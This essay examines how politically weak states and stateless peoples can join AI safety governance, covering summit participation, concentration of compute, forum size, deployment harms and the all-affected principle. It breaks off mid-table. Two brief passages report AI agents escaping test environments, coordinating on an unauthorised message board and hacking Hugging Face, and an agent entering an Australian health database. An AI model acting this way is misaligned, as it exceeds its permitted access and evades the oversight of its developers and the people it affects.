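# How politically weak countries and peoples can take part in AI safety debates

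## What a disempowered polity is and who has taken part in AI safety debates

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes research on making models behave as their developers intend, tests before and after release, and the laws and international agreements that govern both. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. A somewhat larger group of governments, mostly rich ones, wrote the early declarations on keeping them safe. The systems reach almost every country. Many people whose schools, banks and police forces use them live under governments that had no part in those decisions, and some have no government that other states would listen to.

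### Terms

A polity is a group of people organised to govern itself, or claiming to be. Examples include France, an Indigenous nation with its own parliament, and a territory that runs its own courts and army but that other states do not recognise. The word "country" tends to leave out the last two. A disempowered polity is affected by decisions about AI but has little influence on them because it lacks resources, recognition or freedom to speak. The term is relative to the subject, so a state with real influence in talks on oil or fishing can still have almost no influence in talks on AI.

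A stakeholder in a decision is a person or organization that can affect it or is affected by it. When a company decides whether to release a new model, the company, its chip supplier and a government that could block the release can all affect the decision. A clinic abroad that will rely on the model and the speakers of a language in which nobody tested it are also stakeholders, but only because the decision affects them. Disempowered polities consist largely of stakeholders like these.

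Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, also counts leading specialised models and the software agents and robots that run on frontier models. Its definition sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so what counts as frontier AI changes with the technology.

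"AI safety" is harder to define because people disagree about how much it covers. The same report groups the risks of frontier AI into five categories: crime and misuse, damage to public information, failures in critical systems, slow effects on work and society, and catastrophe. Researchers work on a much narrower range. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 72% were in three areas: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to act as people intend). About 1% of the papers studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems already in use.

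This kind of research is well suited to finding model risk, the danger from what a system can do, such as deceive people or aid an attack. It will seldom find deployment risk, the danger from a system's poor fit with the languages, institutions and habits of the place where people use it. People still disagree about whether deployment risk counts as "safety", and weak polities have a stake in the outcome.

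Several labels for groups of countries partly overlap with "disempowered polity". "Global South" usually means Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Oceania and most of Asia. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority" for countries in those regions with a history of economic and racial marginalisation. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Voice and Access in AI*, use "Global AI Majority", which also includes parts of Eastern Europe. These labels are useful shorthand, but they group countries by region rather than by political power. Singapore, for example, is in the Global South on some lists, yet it has attended nearly every important meeting on AI safety.

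### Three kinds of weakness

Lesotho has one vote in the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, the same as the United States. Okolo and Raji also count it among the roughly thirteen African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. But Lesotho has little more than two million people and the UN classes it as a least developed country, so it is unlikely to have the means to employ specialists to read every draft text on frontier AI, let alone test a model.

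The Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, have a different problem. They elect their own parliaments in the three Nordic countries, all of which are rich, but none of these parliaments has a vote at the UN. At meetings of states, the four national governments speak for the Sámi, whether or not they have consulted them. More money would help only a little, because what the Sámi lack is recognition as a party in their own right.

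The Saudi state has both money and recognition. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a scorecard of forty countries from a research group in Beijing under Yi Zeng, ranks Saudi Arabia eleventh for readiness and lists its government as a signatory of the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. But the country bans political parties and holds no national elections. A citizen who disagrees with the government's position on AI has no safe way to say so in public, so the Saudi public can hardly be said to have taken part in the debate, although its government has.

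The distinction matters because a remedy for one weakness can make another worse. Eritrea is poor and has no independent press. Paying for a larger Eritrean delegation would make up for the lack of money, but it would also give more influence to a government that Eritreans cannot contradict.

### Where the debates have taken place

At first, the participants in AI safety debates were mostly researchers and companies. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organized some of the early conferences. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists similar later efforts: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior scientists; the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk; and the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote for themselves. Governments joined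 the debates at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

| Date | Place | Host |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico | Future of Life Institute |
| January 2017 | Asilomar, California | Future of Life Institute |
| 2023 | Oxford | International Dialogues on AI Safety |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| February 2025 | Paris | France, with India |
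| February 2026 | New Delhi | India |
| July 2026 | Geneva | United Nations (Global Dialogue on AI Governance) |

The Geneva meeting, the first of a yearly series open to every UN member state, came more than two and a half years after Bletchley. By then the earlier participants had settled much of the vocabulary.

### Two counts of absence

A widely quoted figure for who was missing comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert body that the UN Secretary-General set up in October 2023. Its members took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, each spanning more than one region:

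- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the Council of Europe group that drafted a treaty on AI (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

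A state counted as a party only if it had endorsed the text itself; belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of the seven, and 7 were party to all of them. The absent states are spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
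| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The 7 is close to meaningless. The seven countries are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives is the G7's own statement, so no other country could have joined every initiative. The 118 is more informative, but the expert body left out UN instruments, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and purely regional ones, such as the African Union's AI strategy. Only the Bletchley and Seoul texts came out of the AI safety summits; the others deal with AI more broadly. Some of the initiatives, including the OECD principles, also accept new adherents, so part of the absence may reflect indifference or a shortage of staff rather than exclusion. The expert body responds that such openness may not bring in enough countries fast enough.

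The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives a smaller and stranger number. The World Internet Conference summarises it as six countries out of forty having signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. The six are France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the Index's own table, however, two of the five items concern military AI, and one is not a declaration at all: it is attendance at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024. (An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.)

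The choice of forty countries is a bigger problem, because South Africa is the only African state among them. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts eleven members in the institutes' network, including two from the Global South, Kenya and Singapore. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that Kenya is the only African member. The Index therefore gives credit for attending a meeting of this network but leaves its one African member out of the sample. It is a reasonable guide to differences among fairly prominent countries, but the UN count is a much better measure of how many states are absent from the debate.

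Both counts have a deeper limit, because signing a statement is not the same as having influence. According to the Index's table, Indonesia and Türkiye signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, and Denmark and Sweden signed at neither. Yet Denmark and Sweden had votes on the European Union's AI Act, which binds the large developers, and it is hard to name anything comparable that Indonesia gained by signing. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025 and became no less important. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, credits India and the African Union with actively shaping the outcome at Paris. It still concludes that a small number of countries dominate agenda-setting and that more than 100 have no meaningful voice.

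Agendas are probably a better test of participation than signatures. The United Nations expert body lists subjects that matter to the absent regions but that the major initiatives seldom take up: governance of training data, access to computing power, help in building expertise, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. A state that signs a text omitting its main concern has taken part only in a fairly limited sense.

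Counting by state also hides two of the three kinds of weakness. The Sámi have no state of their own, so a tally of UN members cannot count them as either present or absent. Saudi Arabia counts as a participant, but the tally does not distinguish its government from the people it governs.

### Why power over AI is concentrated

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University, counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies produced 87 of that year's 95 notable models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone produced 42. Because the underlying list is a hand-picked selection, small differences mean little, but the gap between the top two countries and the rest is large.

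The chips that train and run the models follow the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, using customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. By Epoch AI's figures, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a polity can lack recognition and still have leverage. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan perhaps has more control over the hardware than any other polity, yet it has no UN seat and is not included in the UN's count.

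Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI. Quartz reports Stanford HAI's warning that the Chinese figure badly understates the country's spending, because much of it comes through state funds.

Counts of papers give a rough idea of where safety researchers are. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which covers forty countries, China accounts for 28.8% of the safety papers up to early 2025 and the United States for 28.1%. India, with about a sixth of the world's people, has 784 of some 33,000 papers, or 2.4%. The Index uses a broad definition of safety that includes privacy and data security, so not all of these papers are about frontier models. The neighbouring field of AI bias, which deals with harm to marginalised groups, is not much more evenly spread. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that 48.7% of the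 papers in that field had first authors in the United States, although contributors came from 52 countries.

These concentrations reinforce one another. Training a frontier model takes many chips at once, and Okolo and Raji cite a projection that the cost of training a leading model will reach $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can pay that. Those few attract researchers because they have the chips and offer high salaries, and the researchers' work brings in the next round of investment. Much safety research depends on access to the models, so it also tends to be done near the companies. The governments that host those companies can then ask for tests, threaten rules and call summits that other governments attend.

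Europe is a partial exception. It produced only two of the notable models of 2025, but its rules tend to spread abroad because companies everywhere want to sell to its consumers. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Okolo and Raji are wary of it because a poorer country that adopts the European model takes on rules written for other institutions and budgets, and it may have no means of enforcing them.

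## Whether to include more polities, and the dispute over what safety covers

Some people think that if two countries and a few companies control most of frontier AI, only they need to agree on how to keep it safe. Others think that people with no control over a technology have a greater need for a say in its rules. The two camps often have different dangers in mind, and a forum that suits one danger may be useless for another.

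### The case for small forums

Shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Adan explained in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* why rich governments preferred to discuss AI mostly among themselves, then argued that they were underrating the value of including the Global South. The simplest reason for keeping the group small is speed, because each extra party brings its own demands and can hold up a text that needs everyone's consent.

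Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support this. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and work towards a possible international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). Two months later, the list had grown to 32 states and the European Commission (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). By then, 17 states and 10 AI developers had backed a separate call from President Macron of France. The UN and Barbados held a broader summit in Bridgetown on 23 November but did not plan to negotiate a text.

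However, these were quick agreements on fairly undemanding texts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed Macron's Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power. Binding rules are slow to pass even among similar countries. The European Union, with 27 members, already had a standing legislature and still took about three years to pass its AI Act.

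A small forum can also keep to a short agenda. One roundtable in Bridgetown covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, which someone who had come to discuss loss of control over AI agents might well have considered a distraction. But a longer agenda gives negotiators more to trade. A government that cares little about frontier models may accept rules on them in return for computing power or training, and if the agenda leaves those out, it has no reason to agree.

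Secrecy is a more serious objection to including more polities. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. Their report would itself be dangerous, and sending it to 193 governments would be close to publishing it. This is a good reason to restrict access to test results, but polities can help write the rules without seeing those results. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has around 180 member states, and its inspectors give them conclusions while keeping the details of nuclear sites confidential. Those who see only the conclusions have to trust the inspectors, and they are more likely to do so if they helped decide who inspects and how.

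Another view is that only the states where companies build frontier AI need to agree. Adan argues that most of the risk currently comes from a few countries, so most of it would go away, at least for now, if they adopted responsible policies. The smallest forum of this kind already exists, between the United States and China. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes their narrow deal on AI incidents, which is developing alongside the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's meetings.

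However, keeping a forum small does not make its members willing to cooperate. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that talks between countries about AI must not slide into "global governance". Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that private companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. An agreement between the host states is therefore effective only to the extent that those states can control the companies.

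Frontier AI also affects countries that do not build it. On the day of that Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia does not build frontier models, but it had first-hand knowledge of a failure that a forum limited to the builders would have had to learn about from outside.

### Starting small and widening later

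Many policymakers would prefer a compromise in which a few countries write the rules and the rest join afterwards. Adan gives two precedents. Governments well beyond Europe have copied the European Union's data protection law, and more than 130 countries now support the global minimum tax on companies, which began in the OECD and the G20.

The tax case is less encouraging than it sounds. The agreement of October 2021 spread, but four of the countries in the wider talks, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, declined to join it. Two years later, African states led a successful push at the UN General Assembly for a separate, competing tax convention, largely because they thought the rich countries had kept control of the OECD process.

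Adan's examples of failure have problems too. Adan suggests that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement of 2011 both faltered because excluded countries came to distrust them. But France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012, so the decisive opposition came from within the negotiating parties. Exclusion may have contributed, but neither case is good evidence that it was the main cause.

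A better guide is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. About two dozen states signed at the start, and every UN member has since joined. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries with the cost of compliance, so latecomers could still change the terms. The negotiations, held under the UN, had also been open to all states from the beginning, which makes the protocol an example of early agreement among willing states rather than of talks that excluded the others.

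For AI, then, a small start looks defensible if later arrivals can reopen the text and gain something by joining. Adan worries that the first version will lock in features or framings that make wider support much harder to win, especially if it stresses the dangers of spreading technology, which poorer countries may see as a threat to their development. The states that joined the Finnish and Norwegian call in October and November endorsed a text that others had written. Their support is useful, but they had little chance to shape the text.

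### The case for wide forums

The practical argument for inclusion is that some rules fail if even one country ignores them. Adan's example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs far less computing power than a frontier model. If one government lets someone publish a tool useful for making weapons, people everywhere can download it. More generally, abilities that only a few countries have today tend to spread as costs fall and knowledge leaks.

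How much this proves depends on the rule being proposed. A limit on the largest training runs currently needs the consent of very few governments, and Lesotho's signature would add legitimacy but hardly any safety. A ban on publishing certain tools needs the consent of nearly every government. So does a duty to report attacks by AI agents, because the victims could be anywhere. Advocates of small forums usually have in mind rules that need few governments, while advocates of wide forums have in mind rules that need nearly all of them, which may be why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments.

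Adan also warned that excluded countries would find other partners, and pointed to an AI study group that China had announced within the BRICS group of emerging economies. This has partly come true. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative. Pakistan's foreign minister praised both that body and the UN Global Dialogue in the same speech, however, so joining one does not seem to rule out supporting the other. But Adan addresses the argument to Washington and London and treats other countries as something to win before China does. A government invited for this reason may no longer be invited once the rivalry eases.

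A forum without the Global South also lacks knowledge that people there have. Workers there label much of the data on which companies train their models, and officials there have dealt with problems that seldom come up in rich countries. Costa Rica's science minister said in Geneva in July 2026 that where AI infrastructure is concentrated, evidence about its risks is too. This is a strong reason to include people with that knowledge, but a weaker reason to give their governments a vote. A summit could invite a Kenyan data worker or a Quechua linguist without inviting their governments.

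The remaining argument is that it is wrong to take a decision that will seriously affect people without them, even if it turns out well. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, put a version of this to the Security Council. She said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology from elsewhere, and should not simply receive standards that they had too little part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

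A critic can object that the principle of giving a say to everyone a decision affects is too broad. American interest rates affect nearly everyone, and nobody expects Bolivians to vote on them. A defender can answer that people's claim to a say grows with the size of the harm and the difficulty of avoiding it. A country that refuses to buy an AI model could still be attacked by one. Even so, the principle leaves largely open how much say people should have, which could range from consultation to a veto. The claim also belongs to people, so a government that silences its citizens is badly placed to make it for them.

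### Two reasons for inclusion, two agendas

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argues for wide participation in discussions about dangerous AI capabilities because everyone is exposed to them. Before the Bridgetown summit, he said that companies may develop frontier models in only a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere", and most countries cannot deal with it when it arrives.

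Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, also wants Africans to take part, but wants the discussion to change. Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa, accepts that deception, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons are legitimate worries, but objects that international safety work concentrates on these model risks, while many of the harms Africans already suffer are deployment risks. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot in practice refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. The organisers of the Geneva dialogue framed its safety session around making national rules compatible, so delegates discussed how to fit frameworks together and paid much less attention to what the frameworks should protect people from.

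An earlier and broader version of the complaint came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, introduced a set of commentaries on how the Global Majority understands AI safety. There were six contributors and five regions:

- Africa: Grace Chege, on openly available AI models and what they mean for technical safety research
- Southeast Asia: Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, on the region's small part in global safety talks and how to enlarge it
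- Latin America: Maia Levy-Daniel, on technical safety measures and rules that fit the region
- Oceania: Ben Kereopa-Yorke, on safety from an Indigenous point of view, including control over data and the environment
- the Caribbean: Craig Ramlal, on moving from supplying data to producing AI

In the introduction, Okolo criticises the AI safety summits as exclusive and the usual tests of AI models as American in content. One popular test was the United States bar examination. Okolo suggests adding others, such as the West African school-leaving examination and Thailand's medical licensing test.

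Okolo also wrote that safety discussions dwell on speculative existential risks at the expense of present harm. That criticism is less convincing now. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident did not threaten human extinction, but it was a real loss of control. The point about tests still seems right, and it does not depend on how one judges these risks.

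### A model that passes its tests and does harm

Imagine that a company tests a new model before release. Its testers check whether the model will help someone make a pathogen, break into computer networks, deceive its evaluators or act on its own in unsafe ways. The model does well on all four checks, and the company releases it.

A health ministry then uses the model to translate prescription instructions from English into a language with little medical writing online. The model translates "antibiotic" as "insecticide". Orembo takes this error from the preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel, an expert group that advises member states, which found that machine translation had actually made this mistake and had also confused categories of disease. In the imagined clinic, the doctor cannot read the translation and the patient cannot read the original. The patient throws the medicine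 away or takes the wrong thing. Nobody connects the result with the software, and there is no office to report it to.

The company's tests were accurate for what they measured. The same model might do no harm in a hospital in Lyon, because it was trained on a great deal of medical French and a pharmacist would probably catch the mistake. The danger came from the combination of the model, the language and the clinic, so no test of the model's dangerous capabilities could have found it, though testing in the local language might have.

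Newer models translate better, so it is fair to call the mistranslation a passing problem. It is much less fair to say this of Orembo's other cases. Even if a welfare system becomes more accurate, the people it wrongly rejects still have nowhere to appeal.

Chesterman's essay suggests a harder objection. He argues that existing human rights norms and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety if governments apply them, but that the world lacks red lines for AI that humans cannot control or contain. If so, international meetings should spend their limited time on frontier risk and leave faulty translations to national regulators.

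Orembo answers that this reasoning assumes working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press able to expose failures. A transparency report does some good where a journalist will read it and a judge can act on it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether existing law works where the harm happens. It more or less works in France, but probably not for a patient who would have to sue a Californian company from a district with no lawyer.

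The two kinds of risk also overlap more than either side suggests. An AI agent that can break into a bank is a model risk, but the damage depends on who can respond. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams between them and low-income countries have six. The weak institutions that make ordinary systems dangerous also make frontier systems more dangerous, so poor countries have reason to care about both kinds of risk.

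### What African governments have put first

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, July 2026) gives some idea of whether African governments see it that way. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten states and the African Union. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. For each country they rated how prominent development and safety each were, taking safety to include ethics, governance and risk management.

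All fourteen strategies rated high on development. In the speeches and statements only Morocco fell below high, at medium. Safety varied far more.

| Prominence of safety | Strategies and frameworks | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
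| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Nine countries appear in both columns. Four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) rate lower in what their leaders say than in their strategies, and only South Africa rates higher. Ethiopia drops furthest, from medium-high to low. Civil servants and consultants often draft strategies with reference to foreign examples, so speeches may be a better guide to what leaders care about, though what leaders say also depends on their audience.

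Iluobe and Selvan divide safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety covers near-term problems such as disinformation, biased systems, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" safety covers the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. When African governments discussed safety at all, they focused overwhelmingly on proximate problems and largely left out structural ones.

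The evidence is thin in places, with thirty-five statements from eleven sources, or about three per source. The two researchers excluded some material because of language. They relied on their own judgement for the ratings and give no measure of how far a second reader would agree. They also chose occasions where AI was the main subject and countries that are ahead of most of the continent, so they suspect the wider picture is worse. These limits don't easily explain the uniform enthusiasm for development, but the finer differences between "medium" and "medium-high" deserve less trust.

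One explanation for the imbalance is that safety is a luxury, which governments take up once people have schools and electricity. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept that this has some merit but reply that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already present, so nobody can treat them as a luxury to address later. They add that large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent.

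Iluobe and Selvan, like Orembo, want African governments to take a bigger part in the safety debate, but they emphasize different risks. Orembo wants governments to bring everyday harms to a debate that neglects them. Iluobe and Selvan find that governments already talk mainly about near-term harms, and want them to take up the structural risks. These aims are compatible, but a ministry with two people working on AI would have to choose which to pursue first.

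### What governments asked for in September 2026

The General Assembly's annual debate that month showed little agreement among states with weak influence over AI. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. A common question was whether to slow, or "pace", frontier development so that safety work could keep up.

Vice President Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, told the UN General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He compared AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. Yet Nigeria's own AI strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk, and it is one of the two that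 Iluobe and Selvan rated high on safety. The government may see no contradiction between managing risk at home and resisting other countries' fears abroad.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further and objected to the regulation itself. He argued that government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised AI companies no pre-emptive regulation, tax benefits, and limited liability for businesses that operate with AI agents, so that owners would risk only what they had invested. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) links the promise to a bill in Argentina that would allow companies with no human staff. Critics there, mostly civil society organisations, fear that nobody would answer for the harm such a company did. Argentina was hardly asking for more countries to be included,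 since Milei also wanted the West to lead the technology's development.

Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must keep control over the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, and that Pakistan took the calls for pacing seriously. But he added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries would set the pace at the frontier while restrictions held everyone else back, widening the existing gap in the name of safety. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that keeps every country at its current level hurts the leaders much less than those behind them.

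Barbados was more concerned with who writes the rules than with how fast the technology moves. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every state should have had the chance to shape the rules for AI because AI will affect them all. She was more specific in Bridgetown two months later, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. In response to an interviewer's questions, she agreed that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She also wanted the power to stop using a product to be a condition of its sale.

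Other governments had different priorities. Türkiye wanted a UN convention. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo both linked AI to their minerals.

A wider forum would therefore not produce a ready majority for slowing AI or for Orembo's agenda. Including Nigeria and Argentina would make an agreement to pace frontier models harder to reach, as advocates of small forums predict. Pakistan, however, seems willing to give its support if the countries at the frontier meet its conditions.

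## How to identify the stakeholders and who may speak for them

When Vice President Shettima told the UN that Nigeria would not surrender its technological future to paranoia, he spoke for the Nigerian government. A midwife in Kano might agree, but probably nobody had asked her. Anyone who wants Nigerians in the debate has to work out which of them have a claim to be heard and who can credibly voice it. These are often different people. A child whose school uses an AI tutor has a claim but cannot argue it at a summit. A consultant in Geneva could argue it there, but may have no stake in the outcome.

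Suppose the international network of AI safety institutes is writing a standard for the tests a model must pass before anyone sells it to clinics. Some drafters want developers to test the model in every language that a clinic's patients speak, and others only in the world's thirty most widely spoken languages. The choice matters because technical standards turn values into criteria that people can measure and enforce. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a paper on standard-setting bodies, describes them for this reason as the missing link between international principles and practice.

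### Who has a claim

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law and its modern use to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but it also troubled him. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should be able to take part in US elections because the results mattered so much there.

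The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the most common version of the principle, which includes only the people a decision actually affects, is incoherent. If the drafters vote for tests in small languages, a speaker of Turkana, a language of north-western Kenya, gains and so had a claim to take part, but if they vote against the tests, nothing changes for that speaker, who therefore had no claim. Nobody can know who should take part until the decision has been made. Worse, under this version, a committee that excluded Turkana speakers and then voted against the tests would have been right to exclude them.

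Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome would affect, compared with how things stand now. That covers the Turkana speaker, but someone also chose the options on the agenda. If the options had included a ban on AI in clinics, the ban would have affected other people, so they would need a say in setting the agenda. Since almost anything could go on an agenda, Goodin concludes that the ideal means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this is impossible and instead suggests a body of international law under which people could claim compensation for harm that others' decisions cause them.

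Many decisions, such as where to run a new bus route, have mostly local effects, so one can ignore this conclusion when making them. Frontier AI is much closer to Goodin's extreme case, because companies sell the same model in most countries and an attacker can use it against people in any of them. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) start from the premise that AI affects everyone and infer that its development should arguably be under democratic control.

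The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which only people subject to a rule have a claim to help make it. Andrić (2020) quotes several versions. Ludvig Beckman counts anyone whom a legal rule binds as a subject, while David Miller refers to people whom the decision will coerce. Under either version, if the testing standard became law, the developers it binds would have a claim but, oddly, a patient who took the wrong medicine because of a bad translation would not. Goodin makes the same point with a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishing crews but affects foreign crews too.

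The rival principle, that people subject to a law should have a say in it, also extends beyond a state's borders. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, notes that states often write laws for foreigners abroad, for example against counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. The European Union's AI Act is a newer example. It applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the Union, so a start-up in Accra with customers in Lyon is subject to a law on which Ghanaians had no vote.

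Another view is that outsiders need protection more than votes. *Defining the demos* argues that any group may run its own affairs as long as it does not harm people outside it. An advantage of this approach is that it requires no world electorate. But somebody must decide what counts as harm and stop groups that cause it, and no international court does either for AI.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers can treat people as equals only if they hear those whose lives their systems affect, which is a reason to listen that has little to do with protecting people. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants thought the process was fairer once they could discuss the result and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and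 Buijsman concede that people may have realised they could not improve on the result. But if a chance to talk makes people happier with an unchanged outcome, their satisfaction is weak evidence that anyone took their advice.

The all-affected principle cannot narrow down the stakeholders in AI as a whole, because all eight billion people have a stake in it. It works better for single decisions. If developers test in only thirty languages, for example, the list of people who are worse off is much shorter. Fung and Gray suggest a modest use of the principle as a "democratic tripwire", a sign that something may be wrong when a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it. They add that influence can take forms other than a vote, such as a right to speak at a hearing, a union that bargains, or a law that obliges decision-makers to review how their decisions affect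 others.

Some people also have a stronger claim to a say than others. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people more voting power on decisions that affect them more, and also giving everyone the same total number of votes and letting them choose how to spread those votes across decisions. A world vote on testing standards is unlikely soon, but a small delegation already does something similar when it skips the session on biological weapons and sends both its members to the one on languages.

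### Whom organisers notice

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a model of which stakeholders managers pay attention to. They called the priority that a manager gives to a stakeholder's claim its salience. According to the model, salience rises with the number of these attributes that the manager believes the stakeholder has:

- Power: it can get the organisation to do something it would not otherwise do, through force, money or public standing.
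- Legitimacy: people generally regard its actions as proper or appropriate.
- Urgency: the matter is critical to the stakeholder, and it cannot accept delay.

The combinations give seven classes, which Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit (2019), in *Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition*, set out as follows.

| Attributes the manager sees | Class | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Power, legitimacy, urgency | Definitive | High |
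| Power, legitimacy | Dominant | Moderate |
| Power, urgency | Dangerous | Moderate |
| Legitimacy, urgency | Dependent | Moderate |
| Power | Dormant | Low |
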